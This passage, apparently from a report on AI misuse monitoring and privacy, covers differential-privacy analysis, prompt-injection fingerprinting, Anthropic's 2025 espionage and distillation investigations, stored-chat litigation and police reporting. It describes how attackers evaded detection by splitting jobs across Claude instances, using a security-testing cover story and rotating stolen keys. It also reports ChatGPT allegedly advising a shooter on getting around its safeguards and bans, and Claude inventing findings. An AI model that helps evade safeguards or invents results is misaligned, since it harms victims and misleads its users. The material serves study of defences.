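4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. A model writes the description from the most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

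An instruction hidden in a chat can't reach the model that writes the description, because only keywords from the list get through.

The cost is detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's output. Each noisy step uses up part of the privacy budget, and the parts add up to a total epsilon:

| Total epsilon | Topics that survived |
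|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. When a model compared individual descriptions, it rated Urania's better in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because keywords kept them focused. But Urania loses coverage, and the researchers suspect that it loses some types of conversation more than others. Losing unusual topics does the most harm to misuse detection.

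Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's guesses were right 48% of the time at an epsilon of 25 and 65% at 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee is nearly meaningless at such high values, but the noise evidently still helps in practice. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to requests for making and editing images with Google's Nano Banana model. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer strict guarantees.

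Urania's differential privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so someone who had 30 conversations about an illness gets much weaker protection than someone who had one. The guarantee also covers only what Google publishes, so it does not stop a court or a thief from getting the conversations Google still holds.

### Why a lone attacker stays hidden

Suppose a provider's safety team could see only differentially private results, with an epsilon of 1 for each user and a δ small enough to ignore. The team wants a test that looks at the results and flags when a particular attacker's conversations are among the data. Let f be the chance that the test flags when the attacker is absent, which is its false positive rate, and r the chance that it flags when the attacker is present, which is its recall. If E is the set of results that make the test flag, the definition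 gives:

r ≤ e^ε · f

Differential privacy protects an attacker from the safety team in the same way it protects a patient from a snoop. With an epsilon of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, so the test would miss the attacker at least 99.7% of the time. This limit applies to every possible test, so a better model can't improve on it. A flag is also weak evidence. It can raise a one in 100,000 chance that the attacker was present to at most about one in 37,000.

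The limit weakens when accounts act together. Removing m users from the data is like removing one user m times, so the factor becomes e^(mε):

| Accounts acting together | Highest possible recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 or more | No limit |

The guarantee no longer rules out detecting a campaign of more than six accounts, but detection still depends on the campaign's size relative to the noise and to ordinary use. At an epsilon of 1, the noise in a single count exceeds 10 less than once in 10,000 tries, so 200 accounts working on a subject that usually attracts 50 people would stand out. The same 200 accounts would not be noticeable among 10,000 honest marketers asking similar questions.

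If the privacy guarantee covers each user, a campaign that sends 5,000 harmful requests from one account gets as much protection as an account that sends a single request. If it covers each conversation, as Urania's does, the 5,000 requests may show up, but legitimate heavy users lose protection too.

Clio's informal rules lead to the same limit. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as "a single example of extreme misuse". They also keep the number of clusters secret, because someone could use that number to estimate how large a campaign can grow before Clio gives it its own cluster.

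Aggregate analysis may reveal a campaign, but only as a pattern. To find the accounts behind it, a provider needs records it can search by account. Anthropic used such records to investigate an espionage campaign in 2025.

### Comparing fingerprints of malicious prompts

A company that runs several AI services may be unable to combine their records. Microsoft's office assistant and its consumer chatbot, for example, work under different privacy rules, so staff who find an attack on one can't simply send the prompt to the other. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) propose sending a noisy fingerprint of the prompt instead. The method targets prompt injection, in which they include jailbreaks.

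When one service flags a prompt, its software replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders and computes an embedding of 768 numbers. It keeps only the sign of each number as a bit, then flips each bit at random with a probability of 1/(e^α + 1) to produce a fingerprint. When α is 2, about 92 of the 768 bits (12%) flip. The other services fingerprint their own logged prompts the same way, count the fingerprints that differ from the flagged one in few enough bits, and report only that count.

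Apple's image matching also reduced a picture to a string of bits, but it could find only copies of the same picture, whereas BinaryShield can match an attack that someone has completely reworded. On paraphrased attacks, BinaryShield reached an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, reached 0.77. With more noise (α at 0.25), nearly half of the bits flipped and BinaryShield's score fell to 0.65.

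Half of the pairs in that test were attacks, far more than in real traffic. In a more realistic test, the researchers hid attacks among up to 100,000 mostly ordinary chats. BinaryShield found the right match 79.2% of the time, which is 93% of the accuracy of ordinary embeddings without privacy protection, and searched 38 times as fast.

The privacy guarantee is weaker than it looks, because α is the privacy budget for a single bit. Over 768 bits, the total epsilon can reach 1,536, compared with 1 in the example of the lone attacker. Recovering an unknown prompt from its fingerprint is probably still hard, but anyone who suspects what the prompt said can easily check by computing a fingerprint of that text and comparing the two. About 92 bits will differ if the guess is right, and about 384 if the texts are unrelated.

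The system relies on this weakness, because a service that searches its logs for a known attack is confirming a guess. The fingerprint omits the sender's name, but the design sends some details with it unprotected, such as the region and the tools the model used. This does almost no harm when the prompt is a jailbreak that already circulates online, but it hurts a user whose innocent prompt a classifier flagged by mistake, because the prompt's fingerprint then goes to every other service.

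## Investigating accounts with kept records: the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 an automatic detector at Anthropic flagged activity in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Staff spent the next ten days tracing the activity through a network of accounts. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

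### From the first attack to the last ban

GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its software split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which many honest customers do. People chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

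Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the detection at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2025). Anthropic has several detectors, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search for patterns that security staff have written in advance. One of these alerted human investigators, though Graham did not say which. In its report, Anthropic credits "the sustained nature of the attack", so the detector probably reacted to a build-up of activity rather than a single damning request.

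Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first hostile activity that it could confirm. When a congressman asked why it had taken so long, Graham said the group had used a private network to hide its origin, the separate jobs had looked harmless, and the group had misled Claude with its story about testing.

The group got into a handful of the 30 networks. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. Claude also invented some findings, such as credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The bans could not undo the break-ins, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

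### What the investigators had to read

Anthropic has not listed the records it used, but its findings show what some of them must have contained. Request counts and times showed that software was directing Claude at a rate of several operations a second. The group sent Claude far more data than Claude returned as text, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than giving advice. Technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers helped to identify them, as did their habit of working Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays.

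China had no public holiday in September 2025, and the confirmed attacks seem to have begun around the start of that month. Anthropic therefore probably had records of the group's activity that covered a longer period than the attacks.

Investigators must have examined stored prompts and replies to learn the attackers' cover story and the kind of data they stole, because times and counts can't show either. Anthropic says its staff used Claude extensively to analyse the records. Some of the stored text presumably came from the victims' databases, in which case Anthropic was holding private data about people who had never used its service.

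How long the records were kept also mattered. The two weeks of attacks and ten days of investigation took about 24 days in total, so a 30-day log would still have covered the first attack when the investigation ended. A seven-day log would have lost the first week's records before the attacks were detected. Anthropic has since used such cases to justify compulsory 30-day retention for its most capable models.

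### Little that outsiders could check

Security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can look for. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted one as saying that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who calls the affair "a marketing stunt", and reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubts that attackers could get far more out of AI models than everyone else does.

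Other companies had been more open. As The Stack pointed out, the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for a group it believed was linked to China and using language models. Volexity inferred the use of AI without a provider's chat logs, from signs in the attacks such as their pace, their variety and some nonsensical decisions. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 described people using the company's models to build fairly basic malware, and matched attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods.

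The critics were right about the evidence. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies, but this did not let the public check Anthropic's claims. Even the speed of the attack is unclear. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* quotes Anthropic as describing "thousands of requests per second", while the full report describes thousands of requests at peak, at several operations per second. The doubts mostly concern how independently Claude worked and how useful the report was, and they give little reason to think that no campaign took place.

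Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also makes the best case for monitoring by providers. The attackers planned and prepared their intrusions inside Anthropic's service, where the targets' security teams could not see them. The victims could have seen some of the activity, since scanning a network touches the target's own systems, but only Anthropic could see the attacks on all 30 targets as one campaign.

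### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. It reported that they had conducted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large pools of false accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' unrelated requests.

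The prompts looked ordinary too. In a typical one, Claude was to act as an expert data analyst and explain its complete reasoning. The campaign became visible because tens of thousands of variations on such prompts came from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic then identified the companies mainly from data about the requests:

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
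| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

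Metadata was enough to identify individual researchers in this case, though it is sometimes presented as the harmless part of a record. Anthropic has not disclosed which details identified them, and honest customers' requests may well contain the same details.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over what separates illicit copying from standard industry practice, since AI companies routinely distil their own models. The false accounts broke Anthropic's rules regardless of how that dispute is resolved.

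### The hidden marker in Claude Code

On 30 June 2026 a web developer who writes as Thereallo revealed that Anthropic had also been using software on its customers' computers to look for resellers. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) includes the relevant code from Claude Code. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

Claude Code tells the model the date at the start of a session. If the user had set the program to connect through a server other than Anthropic's, the program checked the computer's time zone and the server's address, then changed the punctuation of that sentence:

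- A time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi turned the hyphens in the date into slashes.
- An address on a hidden list, which included Chinese companies and resellers of Claude, changed the apostrophe in "Today's" to a nearly identical character.
- An address that contained the name of a Chinese AI lab changed the apostrophe to a different character, and an address that met both conditions changed it to a third.

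The marker combined one of four apostrophes with one of two date formats, giving eight combinations, so it encoded three yes-or-no facts. Anyone who connected to Anthropic directly sent the normal sentence.

Thereallo thought it reasonable to look for resellers but objected to the secrecy. A serious abuser could defeat the marker by changing the time zone or the server's name. It could still catch developers with legitimate reasons for an unusual setup, such as a company gateway or a research project. Anthropic could have sent the same facts in a documented field and mentioned it in the release notes.

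*Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, replied on X that the marker was an "experiment" that began in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He added that Anthropic had since found stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the marker. The company removed it within days of Thereallo's post. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that also develops AI models, banned its staff from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks".

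The marker collected far less than an ordinary prompt contains. Keeping it secret did more damage than the collection itself, because Claude Code can read files and run commands on a customer's machine, and customers have to trust that it does only what Anthropic has told them. Apple, by contrast, published its photo-matching design before launch so that critics could attack it. Anthropic has not said how many resellers the marker exposed.

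### Threat reports from 2026

Anthropic's later reports contain more evidence. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes network addresses and domain names that outsiders can check. One of its espionage cases overlaps with an attack that Microsoft described in July.

The largest case is another copying campaign. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used two pools of false accounts and switched to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require identity checks from accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail.

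These investigations exposed the data of people who had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. One customer was analysing surveillance camera data about one person in Chengdu, and another revealed working passwords for several Chinese companies. Xiaomi, another Chinese company, replayed its users' sessions through Claude, including the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Moonshot and Xiaomi caused these leaks, but Anthropic's staff examined the leaked data and publicly described some of it.

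Another investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Staff looked further because the work was planned for a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve, and that used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

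Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search covered many scientists doing harmless work, even if they were breaking location rules.

Stolen accounts cause a different problem. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to connect to Claude. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the attacks blended in with the customers' own traffic. An investigator tracing such an attack has to examine an innocent customer's account, though the customer would probably want to know about the theft.

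Google has seen attackers use AI models in their malware. Its security vice-president, Royal Hansen, testified at the same hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that some malicious programs now request new code from a model during an attack. The model's provider may receive only a short request for code, without a conversation that would explain its purpose.

### Could a less intrusive method have found them?

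Anthropic has not tested its cases against narrower kinds of monitoring, so every entry in this table is an inference from the published accounts.

| Case | Screening each request alone | Aggregate results alone | Metadata alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Perhaps the first alarm, but not the links between accounts | Unlikely, because the jobs resembled honest security testing | Would show heavy automation, but not its purpose |
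| Copying by three companies | Unlikely, because each prompt looked ordinary | Probably the pattern, but not who was behind it | Probably most of it |
| Chikungunya research | Yes, for the first request | Unlikely, because few people were involved | Perhaps the false locations, but not the research |
| Attacks with stolen keys | Perhaps some of the requests | Unlikely | Perhaps, if the thief's traffic stood out from the owner's |
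| Fake dating apps | Unlikely | Perhaps as an unusual group of role-play chats | Probably the reseller accounts, but not the fraud |

The dating apps are the hardest case for screening. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. Someone could recognise the fraud only by knowing that the company was advertising its service as fully human.

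Aggregate analysis would probably have worked best on the copying campaigns because they were so large. Differential privacy mathematically limits how well aggregate results can reveal a single user, but that limit may not have protected GTG-1002, which also used many accounts. However, Anthropic has not disclosed how many, and honest security testers would have made its accounts harder to notice.

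Metadata alone would not have been enough in the espionage case. A legitimate security firm that tests 30 clients with automated tools could produce much the same volume and timing of traffic, and a provider that acted on volume and timing alone would ban the firm along with the spies. Metadata seems more promising for finding resellers, because a provider could look for shared payment cards and synchronised traffic without storing any conversations.

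### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published half-yearly totals of banned accounts since 2024. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and on its *System Trust and Reporting* page as updated in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost their accounts, reproduces the appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
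|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the jump on the page. Resellers' account pools probably account for much of it, but users appealed about 3.5% of bans both before and after. That share should have fallen if the extra ten million bans had affected only throwaway accounts, unless the resellers appealed too. The higher reversal rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

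The figures put only loose limits on the error rate. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If Anthropic was wrong about unappealed bans as often as appealed ones, the share would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably too high, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than someone with thousands of false accounts. But some innocent users will have given up without appealing, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

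Anthropic also bans people for signing up from an unsupported location, so nobody can tell from the totals how often it wrongly accuses someone of serious misuse.

The totals don't show recall either. The threat reports show how long some operations lasted before anyone stopped them, such as two weeks of undetected espionage and a month of attacks with stolen keys, but only for cases that Anthropic eventually found. Operations it never noticed appear in neither the reports nor the totals.

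## Stored chats in court, flagged chats and the police

Anthropic could trace the 2025 espionage campaign because it had kept the conversations. Stored conversations can also reach people neither the provider nor the user intended, and in one lawsuit OpenAI has had to hand millions of them to its opponents. A school shooting in Canada raised the question of when a provider should pass on what it has seen.

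### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to build their AI models, and other news organisations later joined. The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. The evidence was in users' conversations, and OpenAI was deleting many of them. The company normally erases API logs and user-deleted chats within 30 days.

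In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. OpenAI answered that it could not preserve only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, so the court had to choose between preserving far too much and preserving nothing. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

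OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out whom the order affected:

| Service | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes, including chats that users had deleted |
| API without zero data retention | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | No |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve |

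Large organisations that had negotiated better terms therefore kept their privacy, while ordinary subscribers lost the ability to delete their chats. The privacy of a patient described in a hospital's clinical notes depended on a contract the patient had never seen.

OpenAI objected that indefinite retention broke its promises to users, and appealed. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reports that the publishers could still access logs saved under the earlier order, and that OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the Times had flagged. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would keep storing some user data from April to September 2025, under the control of a small legal and security team. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.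 OpenAI may therefore have kept a chat deleted in June 2025 for much longer if the user was in Ohio than if the user was in Paris.

A 30-day limit on logs is only a default that a judge can suspend, even in a case that has nothing to do with the users. Zero retention protected users better, at least for text that no classifier had flagged.

### Twenty million conversations

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the publishers demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. They later asked for a sample of 120 million from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI proposed 20 million instead, partly because of the cost.

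The publishers accepted the smaller number as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered to search it for conversations involving the plaintiffs. Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. The publishers evidently did not trust OpenAI to design the search, which would find only what it was designed to look for.

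OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. In its December 2025 appeal papers, it also objected to an order giving the same 20 million logs to a second group of plaintiffs, who had brought a class action (OpenAI, 2025). On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's decisions and rejected the argument that they would invade users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

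To anonymise the logs, OpenAI ran them through an AI tool that blanks out personal information. The copy it delivered on 15 December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, an average of roughly 1,200 per log based on Wang's figure of about 15.4 million logs. Wang called that copy "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026.

Urania, Google's aggregate analysis system, had the same difficulty because the details that identify people are often the ones that make a record informative. But the redacted logs are a poor test of how much text must be redacted to protect privacy, because OpenAI had an interest in giving its opponents a sample they couldn't use. It told the court its redactions were "intentionally robust". Light redaction is also risky because a conversation can identify someone without naming them. The remaining protection is control over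 access, and OpenAI says its arrangements are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

### Eighty-eight million more

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Wang also required the two sides to agree on a method of removing identities, according to the order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows the copyright cases. The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

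The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026. In the supporting memorandum, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as they call themselves, accuse OpenAI of having misled the court about its own abilities. They allege three things that matter for privacy:

- OpenAI went on deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and had to replace over a million conversations in the 20 million sample because they no longer existed.
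- It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error".
- It told the court that it had no tool for searching its logs for the publishers' content, although it had already built such tools and used them.

If the last allegation is true, it changes who is to blame for the loss of privacy. OpenAI presented itself throughout as defending its users against the Times, but if it could search its logs, it could have kept and produced a much narrower set of chats without freezing everyone else's deleted ones. These are one side's claims, and much of the testimony behind them is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI says that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations and that the Times has used invasive tactics because its legal claims keep shrinking.

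Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the parties in the copyright dispute were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the case without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works.

According to OpenAI, Wang and the Times both pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to hand over five million of its users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

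### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia. In September the American magazine Mother Jones published an account of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises the most serious allegations, which are that ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a gun in a classroom and advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards.

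OpenAI had already banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker once. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly offered tips on how to avoid another ban, and that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over its part in the shooting. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, covers another media report in November alleging that the chatbot engaged in graphic violent fantasies with the attacker in the months before the shooting.

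Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said she was shocked. The federal government said the September report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). At the time, Vennavally-Rao was still trying to get answers from the company.

If the reports are accurate, refusals and classifiers didn't stop the conversations, and a ban closed an account without making its owner any less dangerous. A ban can even leave a provider knowing less about someone who returns under a new name, because the new account has no history.

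The chats also became public in a way that nobody has explained. The Canadian Press notes that Mother Jones did not describe its sources. Few people will mind a mass shooter losing their privacy, but a victim's or witness's conversations could leak the same way. Other records came out through the courts, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* describes documents released after media outlets from across Canada fought for them.

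### When to call the police

A provider that finds violent conversations in an account can warn the user, close the account or tell the police. The argument for telling the police more readily is that the provider sees only what the user typed, while the police may know that the user owns guns, has threatened a classmate or has been visited by officers before. A conversation that looks like dark fiction to a reviewer in another country could look much more serious to police who know these things.

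The case against begins with the number of users, which OpenAI puts at more than a billion a week. Suppose that, among a billion users, 100 a year discuss an attack with the model and then carry it out. Nobody knows the real number, and the detection rates in this table are also invented, but they show how the trade-off changes as the threshold drops.

| Rule for reporting | Attackers reported, out of 100 | Other people reported | Precision |
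|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a named target and signs of preparation | 30 | 1,000 (one user in a million) | 2.9% |
| Middle: a stated wish to attack someone | 60 | 10,000 (one in 100,000) | 0.6% |
| Loose: repeated violent content | 80 | 100,000 (one in 10,000) | 0.08% |

Moving from the strict rule to the middle one reports 30 more attackers and 9,000 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 300 such people for each extra attacker. Moving from the middle rule to the loose one reports 4,500 for each extra attacker. Police may also fail to stop an attacker who has been reported. If they prevented one reported attack in ten, the move to the loose rule would add 45,000 reports of people who would never have attacked anyone for each extra attack prevented.

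Police records can improve these odds a good deal. Suppose that half of the attackers, but only 1% of the others, already have a police file for threats or violence. Under the middle rule, the police would check 10,060 names and find files on 30 attackers and 100 other people. Nearly one in four of these 130 people would be an attacker, and a police force could reasonably visit them all. But a company would have sent the police the names of 10,000 harmless people, which the police might keep. The check would also miss the 30 attackers with no file.

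The 10,000 people would include a disproportionate number of novelists, teenagers showing off, and people who describe violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them. Someone who is suicidal may also talk about weapons, and armed officers at the door could make that crisis worse. Users can appeal a wrongful ban to the provider, but if the provider wrongly reports them, they may never find out why the police are interested in them.

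Each report also becomes less useful as the number of reports grows. If a police force that can properly investigate 500 people receives 10,000 names, it may miss someone it would have caught on a shorter list.

Countries also differ over what counts as a threat. If a global company agrees to report vaguely alarming speech in Canada, governments that are alarmed by criticism of the president will ask it to report that too. Apple's critics made the same argument about its list of images. A rule limited to specific plans to kill people is easier to defend against such requests because it leaves less to interpretation.

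Under American law, a provider may hand over content without legal process in some emergencies, but chats that are merely disturbing probably don't qualify. A provider that wanted to report under the loose rule might therefore need the law to change first.

The case for a lower reporting threshold is strongest for accounts that human reviewers have already banned for threatening violence. A person has already read the text, so a further check reduces the user's privacy only slightly, and the group is far smaller and riskier than the general public. A provider could have a second, specially trained reviewer look at each of these bans and report those with any sign of a real target. This would still produce mistakes, but the provider would not have to lower the threshold of the classifier that scans everyone's chats.

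### When the police ask first

Police can demand conversations through legal process without waiting for a provider to volunteer them, much as Singapore's police obtained contact-tracing data. These demands usually concern particular accounts, so they affect far fewer people than the order for 20 million logs.

Preserving chats for a civil suit can also make them available to police. OpenAI said that the chats it preserved for the Times case could be used only for "meeting legal obligations". Complying with a valid warrant is a legal obligation, so the suit may have let police obtain conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI hasn't said whether that ever happened.

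### The people who read chats to improve the model

Strangers read conversations mainly for reasons other than misuse. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that the messages can include sensitive personal information. In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) points out that under a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, the company that collects the data must tell users about such processing, so OpenAI can't leave this to its contractors.

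Microsoft's abuse reviewers on Azure see only text from flagged customers. People who read chats to improve a product don't need to suspect misuse, and they find useful samples in ordinary chats. A user who worries about human readers therefore has more to fear from product improvement than from misuse detection. That user also has more control over product improvement, because OpenAI lets consumers choose whether their chats are used to improve ChatGPT but offers no such choice for abuse monitoring.

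### Chats as an asset in bankruptcy

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, many of them romantic companions. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and plans to sell its assets. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. On 27 October the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which user data the company could sell and under what terms. So did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one.

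By December the states' opposition had grown to 42 attorneys general. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the sale would cover the data of about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The data includes chat logs, network addresses, locations and "risk scores".

Safety signals are supposed to be less intrusive than stored conversations. If Character.AI's risk scores are such signals, a buyer would learn which users the company's systems had rated as troubled or dangerous, perhaps without knowing how often those ratings were wrong. Providers that store scores instead of text still need to delete the scores.

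The sale also shows that a company's promise about how it will use people's data offers them little protection once the company fails. The users had agreed to a start-up's privacy policy, and the next owner may want their conversations for a different purpose.

### Do people behave differently when they feel watched?

Opponents of monitoring often say that it makes people afraid to ask legitimate questions. The best-known measurement of this effect comes from outside AI. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance of the internet by American intelligence. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so anyone who stopped reading these articles after the leaks was probably avoiding suspicion.

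Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism dropped immediately by a fifth or more, and their upward trend reversed. Views of less sensitive articles did not drop similarly, which makes it less likely that people were just using Wikipedia less. The counts can't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news.

The chilling effect could be larger or smaller for chatbots than for an encyclopedia. People tell chatbots things they would never type into an encyclopedia, so they have more to hide. On the other hand, ChatGPT kept its enormous audience through the preservation order and the reports about contractors, perhaps because most users never heard of either. Users would be more likely to notice a policy of reporting chats to the police, especially after the first wrongful visit made the news. The people most likely to fall silent would be those who had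 been using the chatbot to talk about violent or suicidal thoughts, and the provider could then no longer point them towards help.

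## Who holds the logs: the 2026 dispute over 30-day retention

The 2025 espionage investigation and the New York Times lawsuit both depended on conversations that a provider had kept. In 2026 Anthropic and its business customers disagreed about who should keep such records. Anthropic wanted to keep prompts and replies for 30 days to find misuse spread over many requests. Many banks, hospitals and law firms wanted zero data retention (ZDR), so that no outside company would hold their text. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed letting customers keep the records.

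### Anthropic's rule for its strongest models

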